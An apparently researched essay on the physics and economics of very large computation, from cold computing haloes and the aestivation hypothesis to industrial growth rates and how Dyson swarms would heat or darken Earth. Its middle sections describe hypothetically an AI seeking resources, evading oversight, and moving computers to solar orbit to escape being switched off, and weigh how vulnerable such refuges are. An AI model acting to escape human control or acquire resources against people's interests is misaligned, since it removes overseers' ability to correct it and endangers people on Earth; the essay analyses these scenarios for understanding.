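Online discussions of why astronomers see no Dyson swarms often confuse efficiency with total output. Some people argue that a superintelligence would want the most efficient computing possible, so it would build compact, cold computronium at the edge of its planetary system and minimize its waste heat. From a distance, the machine would look like dead rock. Others reply that it would gain efficiency but have far less energy to use.

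The reply is right. An Earth-sized body at 30 K can radiate only 2.3 × 10¹³ watts, about as much power as people use today. At the Landauer limit, it could erase 8 × 10³⁴ bits per second. A full swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need about 13 times as much energy for each erasure, but it could perform 1.5 trillion times as many erasures per second. Reversible computing would let the dark planet do more computing with the little heat it can radiate, but the swarm could use it too.

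A cold computer doesn't have to be far from the Sun, either. The James Webb Space Telescope, which is about as far from the Sun as the Earth is, keeps most of its instruments at around 40 K behind a sunshield. But a cold computer needs a very large radiator. One square metre of solar panel near the Earth produces about 300 watts, and shedding 300 watts at 30 K takes about 3,300 square metres of two-sided radiator.

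*Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) suggests collecting power as close to a star as possible and computing farther out, where the machines can shed heat more easily. This would need fewer solar cells, since a small collector near the star can supply a lot of power, and it would make shading easier. But radiating a watt of heat at 30 K takes the same 11 square metres wherever the power comes from, so the distant part of the machine would still be huge.

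### Garrett's cold halo

*Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) makes a more careful case for cold computing. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes that advanced civilisations might scatter computers through the outer parts of their planetary systems, where temperatures range from 28 K down to 5 K. Around the Sun, this region runs from about 100 to 3,000 AU. He names these haloes after V. I. Slysh, who argued in 1985 that efficient structures around stars would be cold.

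At 550 AU, sunlight delivers only about five milliwatts per square metre, 300,000 times less than near the Earth. Garrett points out that a computer could still power itself there, because the weak sunlight also makes the place cold. Like the sunlit plate near the Earth, a flat sheet can radiate heat from both faces, so it can act as both collector and radiator at any distance where its temperature would stay well above 2.7 K, the temperature of the background radiation of space.

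At 12 K, the sheet needs 425 square metres of two-sided panel to radiate each watt of heat, so a 100-kilowatt rack would need about 42 square kilometres. Garrett assumes a film that weighs five grams per square metre, similar to present solar sails. A film that radiated the heat from all of humanity's present power use at 12 K would weigh about 4 × 10¹³ kilograms, a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet, and have 17 times the area of the Earth's surface. These figures leave out the computers and the supporting structure, which could easily outweigh such a thin film.

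Low temperatures would also make thermal errors rare and let superconductors, which carry current without resistance, work without refrigeration. By Garrett's figures, some superconductors would work beyond about 9 AU, magnesium diboride beyond 51 AU and niobium beyond 900 AU. The raw material would come from small icy bodies with almost no gravity, and satellites on neighbouring orbits would pass one another at only metres per second. But light would take more than six days to cross a halo with a radius of 550 AU.

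Garrett accepts the formulas behind Wright's argument for small, hot swarms but suggests that material may not be the scarce resource. He says hot swarms give the most computing per kilogram, but a civilisation short of energy would care about computing per joule, which is highest in cold swarms.

But the haloes he hopes to find would use only between a ten-millionth and a ten-thousandth of their star's light, so their builders would not be short of energy. If a halo's film could survive 600 K, moving it from 12 K to a hot orbit near the star would multiply the erasures per second by about 125,000 (a factor of 50, cubed). The cold film would have to last about 125,000 times as long as the hot one to perform as many erasures. The other advantages, such as superconductors and quiet orbits, are therefore better reasons to build a partial halo than the Landauer limit.

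The energy argument works for a complete halo, because capturing all of the Sun's light and using it at 12 K would allow 33 times as many erasures as using it at 394 K. Garrett estimates that the film alone would weigh 8 × 10²⁶ kilograms, or 0.4 times the mass of Jupiter. Jupiter would be a poor source, because it is mostly hydrogen and helium, which can't form a solid film. A dim red dwarf would be a better place to build one, because its 12 K region is only about 21 AU from the star and the film needed to catch all its light would weigh a fifth as much as the Earth.

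Running cold wouldn't hide such a machine, because at a given power, cooler radiators emit the same amount of heat at longer wavelengths. Garrett calculates that existing surveys could detect a halo using about 7 × 10¹⁹ watts around a star 33 light-years away. The dark planet described above would be invisible mainly because it used three million times less power than this halo. The paper predicts that the heat would have a broad spectrum with no lines, although *Cold Compute Farm* (Koberlein, 2026), a popular summary of the paper, says it would probably appear in a single narrow band.

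### Computing clouds around old stars

Greg Laughlin and Fred Adams, the astronomers who warned of a computational energy crisis, worked with two colleagues at Yale and chose asymptotic giant branch stars as a site because natural processes there would do some of the building. These stars are near the end of their lives and have swollen up and begun to blow off a dusty wind. According to Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), the star would supply energy and carbon-rich dust, and its wind would carry the dust to the right distance. Molecular-scale machines would assemble the grains into tiny computers that communicate by radio at wavelengths the dust hardly absorbs.

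The cloud would be about 220 AU in radius, with a temperature of 150 to 200 K and roughly the mass of the Earth. It could perform at most 3 × 10⁵⁰ bit operations per second, more than 2,000 times Wright's limit for a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun. Most of that advantage comes from the star's greater power output rather than the cloud's low temperature. At the Landauer limit and 175 K, that rate requires about 5 × 10²⁹ watts, or 1,300 times the Sun's output.

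The wind that delivers the material also carries the computer away, so the builders would have to replace it about every 300 years. The star's dusty phase lasts only around 10,000 years. One reader of Centauri Dreams objected that a civilisation would dismantle its planets rather than delay its growth until its own star reached this stage. The objection is persuasive for the Sun, which will not reach it for billions of years. The plan makes more sense for a civilisation that can travel to a suitable star.

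Laughlin and Adams list about 200 objects in infrared surveys with roughly the right brightness and temperature. This is weak evidence for computers, since old stars naturally produce warm dust. They propose checking the width of the spectrum, because a single-temperature cloud would have a narrower spectrum than natural dust clouds, which contain dust at many temperatures. Their work remains an informal working paper.

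### Waiting for the universe to cool

No machine that radiates to the sky can run colder than the sky, but the sky is cooling. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) uses this to suggest the "aestivation hypothesis", named after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. Under this hypothesis, old alien civilisations may have gathered their resources and gone dormant until the universe is cold, which would explain why nobody has seen them.

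The background radiation cools as the universe expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature of around 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can at today's 2.7 K, so the energy in the Earth's mass would support more computing than the energy in the mass of the whole observable universe could now.

A real machine would gain less, because running heats it. Sandberg and colleagues find that, for a machine of fixed size using power P, the rate of erasures grows as P^(3/4), while the total from a fixed store of energy falls as P^(−1/4). This is why cutting the power ten-thousand-fold in the 300 K and 30 K example raised the total tenfold. They also imagine a civilisation spread over a supercluster of galaxies, which a message would need 326 million years to cross. The civilisation would burn all its ordinary matter in 10³³ years,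 before protons might decay, and run at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K. They give its total as 10⁸⁰ erasures, but their own figures for power, time and temperature imply about 10⁹⁰.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that most of this waiting is unnecessary. The entropy from erasing a bit can go into the background radiation, but also into any matter that has not yet settled to a uniform temperature, and the universe is full of such matter. The aestivation argument relies on the assumption that the entropy must go into the background radiation, which would make the energy needed to erase a bit depend on the radiation's temperature.

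Suppose, for example, that one kilogram of water is at 360 K and another is at 280 K. A perfect engine running between them can power a machine that erases bits and puts the entropy into the cooler water. The machine can make about 7 × 10²⁴ erasures before both kilograms reach 320 K, whatever the temperature of the sky. All the energy is still in the water, which can drive an engine again when the sky is colder. By the formula in Bennett and colleagues' appendix, the number of erasures possible later falls by exactly the number already done, so computing early doesn't change the total.

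A civilisation would gain by waiting only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it to one temperature. Even then, Bennett and colleagues argue, it could enclose some of the background radiation and use it as a new place to put entropy. They conclude that the cooling of the universe is a further reason for a civilisation to expand, and not yet a reason to lie dormant. They accept that the cold future offers a huge gain, but argue that a civilisation can compute now without giving it up.

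This reply is convincing as thermodynamics, but it requires the civilisation to keep its heat. Every design described so far radiates its heat into space, and a machine that ran on stored fuel at 300 K and did the same would lose the later gain. Keeping the heat is hard on a large scale, since even Jupiter would warm by more than a degree a day if it absorbed the Sun's entire output.

Unlike stored fuel, sunlight is released whether or not anyone uses it. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star radiates away only about 0.07 percent of its mass in its lifetime, so a patient civilisation could let its stars burn and save the remaining mass. If a swarm computes with sunlight today, its builder could have saved that energy only by storing the light or putting out the Sun.

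## Whether an AI seeking computation would leave Earth first

An AI that sought as much computation as possible would sooner or later run into the Earth's limits. The argument that it would then build in space has four steps:

1. More computation helps with almost any goal, so an advanced AI would try to get more of it.
2. Computers need power and cooling.
3. The Earth can supply only so much of each.
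4. An AI that kept adding computers would therefore end up with most of them in space.

The same reasoning applies to people who direct an AI. The AI or the people directing it are a compute-maximising system if they seek as much computation as they can get, as an end or as a means. The limits on power and cooling are well established, but it is less certain that an AI would want so much computation or could keep growing long enough to need the Sun. The argument also covers only where most of the computers would end up, not where the AI would build first.

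### Why an AI might seek computation

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence. An AI that designs drugs and an AI that trades shares would both do better with more computers, so both have a reason to acquire them, even if neither values computers for their own sake. The extreme case is the AI described earlier, which turns all available mass into hardware to settle a mathematical conjecture. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) describes a related danger, in which an AI whose goals don't fully match ours evades human oversight and alters the Earth's environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to human survival.

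Critics doubt the tendency is so general. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found some bias towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that developers could get the benefits of advanced AI from many separate services, each with a limited task, instead of from one agent with an open-ended goal.

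Many goals also need only modest computation. An AI trying to prove a conjecture, for example, could stop once it had a proof. Where more computation helps, the returns may shrink quickly. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that an economy a trillion times larger might extend short-term weather forecasts by only about a week.

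Defenders of the argument reply that an AI could always use more computers to check its proof again or to guard against threats. That is true of an AI that maximises its chance of success regardless of the resources it uses, but not of one that stops when the result is good enough or one whose designers penalised it for using resources.

Instrumental convergence can matter even if it doesn't hold for every AI system. Suppose that one of a hundred equally large systems doubles its computers every year while the others stay the same size. After seven years it has more computers than all the others combined, unless they or the people in charge stop it. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can restrain the few systems that expand.

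### How much energy the Earth can supply

Forethought estimates that the energy available to AI chips could grow about 300,000-fold on Earth, and about another billion-fold if collectors in space captured all the Sun's output. In early 2025, AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. To get the figure for Earth, Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent, and that solar power could raise the economy's energy capture about 3,000-fold.

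The 3,000-fold increase is plausible only from a low starting point. A 3,000-fold increase in all human energy use would bring it to 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, three times what 20-percent-efficient solar panels could produce if they covered all land and sea. The same increase in electricity alone, from about 3.7 terawatts, would bring it to 1.1 × 10¹⁶ watts, which would still require covering nearly 60 percent of the planet with those panels. But Forethought leaves at least 70 percent of the electricity for other uses, and a compute-maximising system might take nearly all of it. Five orders of magnitude is therefore a reasonable estimate for the Earth, though such a system might reach it with fewer panels.

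### Forty-four doublings

Any long period of rapid growth in power use would reach the Earth's limits early. If power use doubled every year from 20 terawatts, it would reach 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs in about six years. It would equal all of that sunlight about seven years later, and the Sun's full output about 32 years after that.

The table gives the number of years needed to reach each level. The last column starts from the 55 gigawatts that data centres used in 2025.

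| Power use | All human energy, doubling every year | All human energy, doubling every two years | Data centres only, doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight (1.2 × 10¹⁵ W) | 6 | 12 | 14 |
| Runaway greenhouse, if all of it is added heat (3 × 10¹⁶ W) | 11 | 21 | 19 |
| Equal to absorbed sunlight (1.2 × 10¹⁷ W) | 13 | 25 | 21 |
| The Sun's full output (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) | 44 | 88 | 53 |

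Suppose that power use on Earth stops growing at one of these limits but total power use keeps doubling. After one doubling, half of the power would be used in space. After ten, Earth's share would be less than 0.1%. Continued growth alone would therefore put most computing in space.

### How fast machines could multiply

Doubling every year would be far faster than energy use grows today, but some researchers think automation could cause it. In an industrial explosion, AI and robots build factories that make more robots, which build more factories. Forethought divides this process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Robots then take over the physical work and begin to copy themselves, with their number doubling in about a year at first. Eventually, very small machines might double in days or weeks, as populations of fruit flies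 and rats can.

In one of its estimates, Forethought puts the yearly output of US manufacturers at about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so a manufacturing sector that made only more factories would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut that time to a year or less.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure using a different method. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow if it made its own workers. With the production methods of 2017, it could double roughly every year. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces and extra factories are useless without extra workers.

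The first doublings would take longer. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. If each later doubling took a year, power use would reach 1 percent of absorbed sunlight after ten years instead of six. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double closer to once every two years.

Robot production gives these estimates some support. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months, though from a tiny base. Manufacturers made 570,000 robotic arms a year, but that number was doubling only every eight years. Epoch AI estimates that a surge in demand like that of the Second World War could make production of established types of robot double every 10 to 16 months, even with human workers and managers. But robots are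 only part of an economy, and power stations take longer to build.

Growth could become faster still. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* estimates how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy needed to build another like it. Present silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. The article proposes thin panels that last only a year, because in such a fast-growing economy a panel needs to last only long enough to help build its successors. A system of these panels, with batteries and a thousand kilometres of power lines, could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Allowing for factories and transport delays, it could double in ten days to a month. The design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and making robots and chips could take longer than making panels. At one doubling a month, though, power use would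 go from 20 terawatts to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs in half a year, leaving very little time to build a space industry.

Commenters on *AI industrial takeoff part 1* doubt that ordinary demand would support such growth, because robots would push down wages and people might not be able to afford what the robots made. This objection, like Murphy's case against endless growth in energy use, is weaker against a compute-maximising system, which would use the output itself.

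### Why most of the building would start on Earth

The mines, power stations and chip factories are all on Earth. A builder who adds to them can use existing roads, machine tools and suppliers, while a builder on the Moon has to bring or make everything. Data centres on the ground are also easier to cool, connect and repair than satellites.

Moving growth on this scale into space by rocket would be extremely difficult. At SpaceX's claimed 70 kilowatts per tonne, satellites with a total power of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts would weigh about 17 billion tonnes. Launching them would take 110 million Starship flights, or about 300,000 a day for a year.

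The energy for these launches is a smaller problem than the number of rockets. A Starship burns about 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 150 tonnes, which is about 330 megajoules per kilogram of payload. A satellite that produces 70 watts per kilogram would take eight weeks to generate the energy used to launch it. Launching material from the Moon would take much less energy, though someone would first have to build an industry there. A kilogram needs only 2.8 megajoules to escape the Moon's gravity, and the same satellite could generate that much per kilogram in 11 hours.

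Fossil fuels are another reason to stay on Earth at first. Forethought suggests that a race to grow during an industrial explosion might encourage heavy use of oil and gas on Earth, which would provide a single large boost but delay the move to space. A gas turbine can start running before anyone has built a rocket factory, and its owner may not pay for the damage to the climate.

The boost would be short. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, though coal and gas would last longer. The figures given earlier for deuterium imply that all the coal, oil, gas and uranium together hold less than 8 × 10²³ joules. If power use started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, it would consume that much energy in about ten years.

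Shulman expects much the same order. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks a growing machine economy would reach the limit of how much heat the Earth can release, which would eventually push activity off the planet. He sees little need for computer chips to stay on Earth, since they could send their results down from space.

### Why some machines might leave early

A builder could start a small industry in space long before the Earth ran out of room. Space offers almost unlimited sunlight, and a builder there doesn't have to compete with people for land. Forethought observes that as data centres grow, the obstacles to putting them on the ground get worse, while the obstacles to putting them in orbit ease.

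Suppose a space industry begins with one gigawatt and can copy itself from local materials. If it doubled every year, it would take 20 years to reach 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, which industry on Earth could reach in six. Even if it doubled every six months, it would need ten years. Industry on Earth would start about 14 doublings ahead, so most of the computers would be on Earth at first, even if the builder started in both places on the same day.

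The long-term gain could still justify an early start. If the space industry always grows at the same rate, sending the first machines a year later delays the finished swarm by a year. During the lost year, the swarm would have used about 300 billion times as much energy as an Earth limited to 1 percent of its absorbed sunlight would use.

The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so a very patient AI that delayed by a year would lose only about one five-billionth of the Sun's remaining energy. Waiting would be worthwhile if it made success even slightly more likely, so the AI would have little reason to hurry into space just to start sooner. The stronger reasons to leave early are to claim the Sun's energy before a rival does and to get away from people who might switch the AI off.

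### Hard to enter, easy to destroy

A computer in orbit is difficult to break into physically. Forethought points out that nobody works on board or visits for maintenance, and nobody can plug in a storage device. This removes two of the hardest problems in protecting an AI model from theft, which are dishonest employees and physical access. No existing data centre meets the research organisation RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand the most determined attacks by states.

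An orbiting computer's links to the ground would still be open to attack. In 2022, attackers broke into Viasat's ground network and disabled thousands of modems across Europe. Armies can also jam the radio signals. During Iran's jamming campaign in 2026, more than 80 percent of the data sent over Starlink failed to arrive. SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10 percent in some areas but did not fully restore the service. A computer that already had its instructions could keep running through such an attack.

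Satellites are also easy to see and destroy, because they follow predictable paths and their radiators glow in the infrared. Forethought estimates that an anti-satellite missile costs tens of millions of dollars, while the satellite it destroys costs a few million. Shooting down a million satellites one at a time would cost tens of trillions of dollars. But an attacker willing to endanger its own satellites could damage many at once by releasing debris into a crowded band of orbits or setting off a nuclear weapon there. According to US military intelligence, China is working on microwave weapons that could disable electronics without creating debris.

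An AI hoping to escape human control would gain little from low Earth orbit, because missiles can reach that orbit within minutes. Solar orbit is safer, since a weapon launched from Earth would usually take months to arrive and the AI could see it coming.

Even far from Earth, the AI would still depend on Earth's factories. If 9 percent of its chips failed each year, as Forethought assumes, it would lose half of them in just over seven years without new supplies, and people could refuse to launch replacements. Space would become a lasting refuge only once it had its own mines and chip factories, and people would have years to notice anyone building those.

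### Better software instead of more computers

An AI could become much more capable without using any more power. Forethought estimates that better software could make training about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient. It puts a human brain's lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP and expected GPT-6's training to require 10²⁹, which is five orders of magnitude more. It adds another four to ten because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution probably didn't find the best way to learn. This is the least certain of Forethought's estimates, because nobody knows how close today's methods are to the best possible ones.

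The table shows how much each kind of improvement could add to effective compute, which counts better software as though it were extra hardware.

| Source of improvement | Factors of ten |
|---|---|
| Better software | 12 |
| More efficient chips | 6 |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | 5 |
| More chips, using the rest of the Sun's output | 9 |

About 23 of the 32 factors of ten are available without leaving the planet. An AI would probably exploit the software gains first, since it could test a better training method in weeks and would need no mines or rockets. This is another reason to expect early progress on Earth.

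An AI with better software would still have reason to expand. Efficient software makes each extra computer more useful, and the software gains end once the AI has found the best methods. After that, the AI could do more only with better chips or more energy.

### Would superintelligence need too much power?

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would need more power than any country could supply. They estimate the power as

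E_brain × f × G × s

where E_brain is the power of a human brain (12 watts), f is how many times more energy a computer needs to do the same work, G is the number of people the AI must match and s is how far it must surpass them. They set f at 2.7 × 10¹³, G at eight billion and s at three, because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's output. Surpassing a single person by the same factor would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, almost 50 times what all of humanity uses.

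Nearly everything depends on f, which comes from a detailed biological simulation of part of a mouse's brain by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. Simulating one second of activity in ten million neurons required 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Stiefel and Coggan scale this up to 2.7 gigawatts for a human brain, then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran about that many times slower than real time. They say 2.7 gigawatts is 900 million times the brain's 12 watts, but it is only 225 million times. Correcting this divides both results by four.

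A much larger error is to treat the energy needed to simulate a brain's biology as the energy needed for intelligence. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, estimates that a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 years. Chips that perform 10¹³ FLOP per joule would need between about ten watts and one kilowatt to do the same computation in the same time. Stiefel and Coggan's value of f implies 3 × 10¹⁴ watts.

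Stiefel and Coggan argue that a machine must match the brain's complexity and that clever programs cannot replace it. But Binder notes that by August 2026, AI systems had begun to produce original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics. Those systems ran in existing data centres, which together use far less power than even the smaller estimate. Unless such proofs need far less than human intelligence, the formula greatly overstates the power required. Stiefel and Coggan limit their conclusion to present computer designs and think hardware modelled on biology might succeed.

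Jacob Cannell makes a narrower case based on the brain's efficiency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, had written that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave an AI plenty of room to improve its own hardware. Cannell replied that the brain is already close to the limit for ordinary, bit-erasing computers, because he thinks a synapse works as an analogue multiplier, which needs far more energy than a simple switch. He therefore rejects the idea that an AI could quickly make itself vastly more intelligent without using much more power.

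One reader replied that a superintelligence could simply be bigger, perhaps filling a factory, and that the output of a single power plant might be enough for it to overpower humanity. Cannell answered that a gigawatt would run about a million of the AI chips of the time, but Nvidia was making fewer than 100,000 of its best chips a year. He accepted, though, that hardware as efficient as the brain could run 100 million human-like minds on one gigawatt. The chip shortage he described has eased since 2023, and companies now plan data centres of a gigawatt or more.

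The reader's reply is convincing because, even if Cannell is right about the brain, the limit is on computation per watt, and an AI could use more watts. Shulman estimates that capturing 5 to 10 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth would provide a million watts per person, enough for 50,000 computers that each match a human brain on 20 watts. An AI could therefore do far more thinking than all of humanity without leaving the planet. If matching a brain took more than 20 watts, a growing AI would reach Earth's limits sooner and have a stronger reason to leave.

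### People directing AI

The argument doesn't depend on an AI having goals of its own, because governments and companies that used AI to pursue more computation would face the same physics. Binder thinks competition would make restraint difficult. In an economy that doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's output and could build four times as many weapons. If one country banned the robots, another could allow them and grow richer.

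People need the Earth to stay habitable, which gives them a reason to leave early that an AI indifferent to living things would lack. They would want to stop increasing their waste heat when it reached around 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, or preferably well before. The AI could continue until the bare Earth was radiating at 600 K. It would then be using about 3,000 times as much power, after nearly 12 more doublings, though the extra power would have to come from fusion or from collectors in space.

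An AI might move its computers into space early because its designers had made it protect the Earth. An AI indifferent to the Earth might move them later, after using whatever the planet could supply. Rival governments could also keep using up the planet's resources if each feared that stopping first would let the other pull ahead.

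## What large-scale computing would do to people on Earth

An AI seeking computation could harm people on Earth even if it eventually had nearly all its computers in space. Some supporters of faster AI development argue that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the Earth's resources. But long before most of its computers were in space, an AI could heat the Earth while its industry was still there. Later it could block the sunlight or use the planet as raw material.

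### Heat during an early build-up

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that waste heat or other by-products of an AI's industry could make the Earth uninhabitable without any intent to kill, according to Mindplex's review, *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die as a side effect when indifferent AIs use the world's resources. The book also tells one extinction story in detail, but *Resources for Part II*, part of its online supplement, says the story isn't a prediction.

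Forum discussions put numbers on the heat. In one of them, a commenter claims that molecular machinery would use 10 kilowatts per kilogram, so that 16 kilograms of it per person, for ten billion people, would melt the polar ice caps. That power density is about 30 times that of Nvidia's computer for satellites. The total mass would be only 160 million tonnes, less than a tenth of the steel the world makes in a year. The total power would be

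16 × 10,000 × 10¹⁰ = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ watts

or about 80 times what people use now. Spread over the Earth's surface, this is 3.1 watts per square metre, slightly less than human greenhouse gases now trap. It would all count as added heat only if it came from fusion or from collectors in space.

The simple heat-balance equation gives just under one degree of warming. Feedbacks from water vapour and ice would raise this to about 2.4 degrees, on top of the warming from greenhouse gases.

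Ice sheets respond slowly to warming of this size. Warming and melting all the ice on Greenland and Antarctica would require about 10²⁵ joules, which would take 200 years even if all the machines' heat went into the ice. The planet would actually radiate most of that heat to space, and the oceans would absorb most of the rest. Climate scientists expect that several degrees of lasting warming would melt Greenland and West Antarctica over thousands of years, raising the sea by roughly ten metres. Most of the ice is in East Antarctica, and much of it would probably survive. The claim is therefore right about the power, but it exaggerates how much ice would melt and omits how long the melting would take.

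The same commenter suggests that boiling the oceans would take only a couple more orders of magnitude of power. A hundred times as much power, 1.6 × 10¹⁷ watts, would push the Earth past the runaway greenhouse threshold, but well-mixed oceans would take more than a century to reach 100 °C.

Heat would kill people well before it reached the runaway threshold. A human body can't cool itself for long in saturated air above about 35 °C. About 7 degrees of warming would bring such conditions to some regions, and 11 or 12 degrees would bring them to most places where people now live. If warming stayed proportional to added heat, 12 degrees would require about 8 × 10¹⁵ watts, a quarter of the runaway threshold. An industry whose heat output doubled every year would reach this level less than three years after passing 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. At that level, the upper 100 metres of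 the sea would warm by at most 1.7 degrees a year, so people would have a few years before the worst heat.

### What an AI would gain by overheating the Earth

A builder that limited its waste heat on Earth to 1 percent of the sunlight the planet absorbs would give up at most about 12 doublings of its industry. Ruining the Earth would therefore save at most 12 years if industry doubles every year, or four months if it doubles every ten days. It would save less time if a space industry were already growing on its own. One forum estimate is that boiling the oceans would speed up expansion by at most several years, and more likely by a few days.

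A head start of a few years hardly matters to an AI without rivals, because the Sun will keep shining for billions of years, but it could decide who wins if an AI or a government is in a race. Waste heat on Earth is therefore most dangerous when several powers are competing and growth is slow enough that starting on Earth gains them years.

### Losing visible light

A dense swarm inside the Earth's orbit would stop sunlight from reaching the Earth directly. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) notes that a complete sphere gives off as much power as its star. Once its temperature had settled, a complete swarm would therefore send the Earth roughly the same 1,360 watts per square metre as before, but as infrared.

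Plants can't live on a swarm's waste heat alone. They use light with wavelengths between about 0.4 and 0.7 microns, which makes up about two-fifths of the power in sunlight. A swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun would be at 630 K and glow most strongly at 4.6 microns, with less than a ten-billionth of its power at wavelengths below 0.7 microns. Nearly all food chains would collapse, and the world's stored grain would last less than a year. The air would still hold enough oxygen for people to breathe for hundreds of thousands of years.

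The effect on climate is less certain. Clouds, ice and oceans reflect much less infrared at these wavelengths than visible light. If the Earth absorbed all the infrared, it would take in 340 watts per square metre instead of 238, enough to exceed the runaway threshold. But water vapour and carbon dioxide would absorb some of the infrared high in the atmosphere and radiate part of it back to space, which would reduce the heating at ground level. It is hard to tell how hot the surface would become without a detailed climate model.

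A small swarm could be worse for people on Earth than a complete one. Suppose a belt of satellites circled the Sun at Mercury's distance, exactly in the plane of the Earth's orbit. It would have to be about 850,000 kilometres high to hide the whole Sun from the Earth, and it would catch only 0.7 percent of the Sun's light. The belt's waste heat would spread in many directions, so the Earth would receive only about one percent of the power it normally gets from the Sun. The land would freeze within months and the oceans over centuries. Tilting the belt by seven degrees, like Mercury's orbit, would limit the shading to about two weeks, twice a year. An AI could avoid this disaster with almost no effort, but it would need a reason to do so.

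People would also have little time to react. In the 30-year plan for dismantling Mercury, the swarm doubles every six and a half months. It would block 1 percent of the Sun's light about three and a half years before it was complete. It would block the last half of the light in the final six and a half months.

### Peters's photovoltaic Dyson sphere

In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), the physicist Ian Marius Peters calculated how hot a sphere of solar cells would become and how it would affect the Earth. He concluded that only a sphere larger than the Earth's orbit could keep its cells cool enough to work well and still let life on Earth continue.

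| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere well inside the Earth's orbit | Too hot for efficient cells, or blocks too much of the Earth's sunlight |
| Complete sphere at 1 AU | About 400 K, with cells at most 25 percent efficient |
| Complete swarm outside the Earth's orbit | Warms the Earth by 140 degrees |
| Partial swarm at 2.13 AU, covering 22 percent of the sphere | Captures 4 percent of the Sun's power and warms the Earth by less than 3 degrees |

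The figures for the sphere at 1 AU come from an article in pv magazine, and the 140-degree figure comes from Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*.

A swarm outside the Earth's orbit doesn't block direct sunlight, but its inner faces radiate heat inwards, and the Earth absorbs some of it. With a complete black sphere of radius R, in astronomical units, the added heat at the Earth's surface would be about

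1,361/R² watts per square metre

on top of the usual sunlight. At 2.13 AU this is 300 watts, which would more than double what the Earth absorbs and set off a runaway greenhouse. Peters's 140 degrees would fit a sphere at about 1.2 AU in the simple equation with a fixed greenhouse effect. To keep the added heat down to 1 percent of absorbed sunlight, the sphere would have to be about 24 AU away, between Uranus and Neptune.

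The partial swarm also depends on sending enough of its heat outwards. In the simple equation, three degrees of warming corresponds to about 10 watts per square metre. Black panels that radiated equally from both faces would send about 30 watts per square metre back inwards. Peters's design couples the cells to a black outer surface, which can send more of the heat outwards. If his model leaves out the feedbacks from water vapour and ice, the true warming would be more than twice as large. He thinks people would need a way to control the planet's temperature before building even this version.

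His partial swarm would still generate 1.56 × 10²⁵ watts of electricity, about 780 billion times the power people now use in all forms. A builder who cared about the Earth could therefore have a great deal of power. But a compute-maximising system with little material would get more computing from a hot swarm close to the Sun, which would block the Earth's light.

### Using the Earth as material

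Peters estimates that his partial swarm needs 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon. Mercury is mostly iron and probably contains less than half that much silicon. The Earth's rocks contain about six times the required amount, and Venus has nearly as much as the Earth. But the estimate corresponds to cells about 0.2 millimetres thick, similar to ordinary silicon wafers. Films a hundredth as thick would need a hundredth of the silicon, which a builder could get without mining the Earth.

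The Earth is also difficult to take apart. Lifting all its material out of its gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, or roughly 40 megajoules per kilogram, more than seven times the figure for Mercury. Taking asteroids apart needs almost none of this energy, and they have no weather. They would suit an early space industry, although the whole asteroid belt has less than one percent of Mercury's mass.

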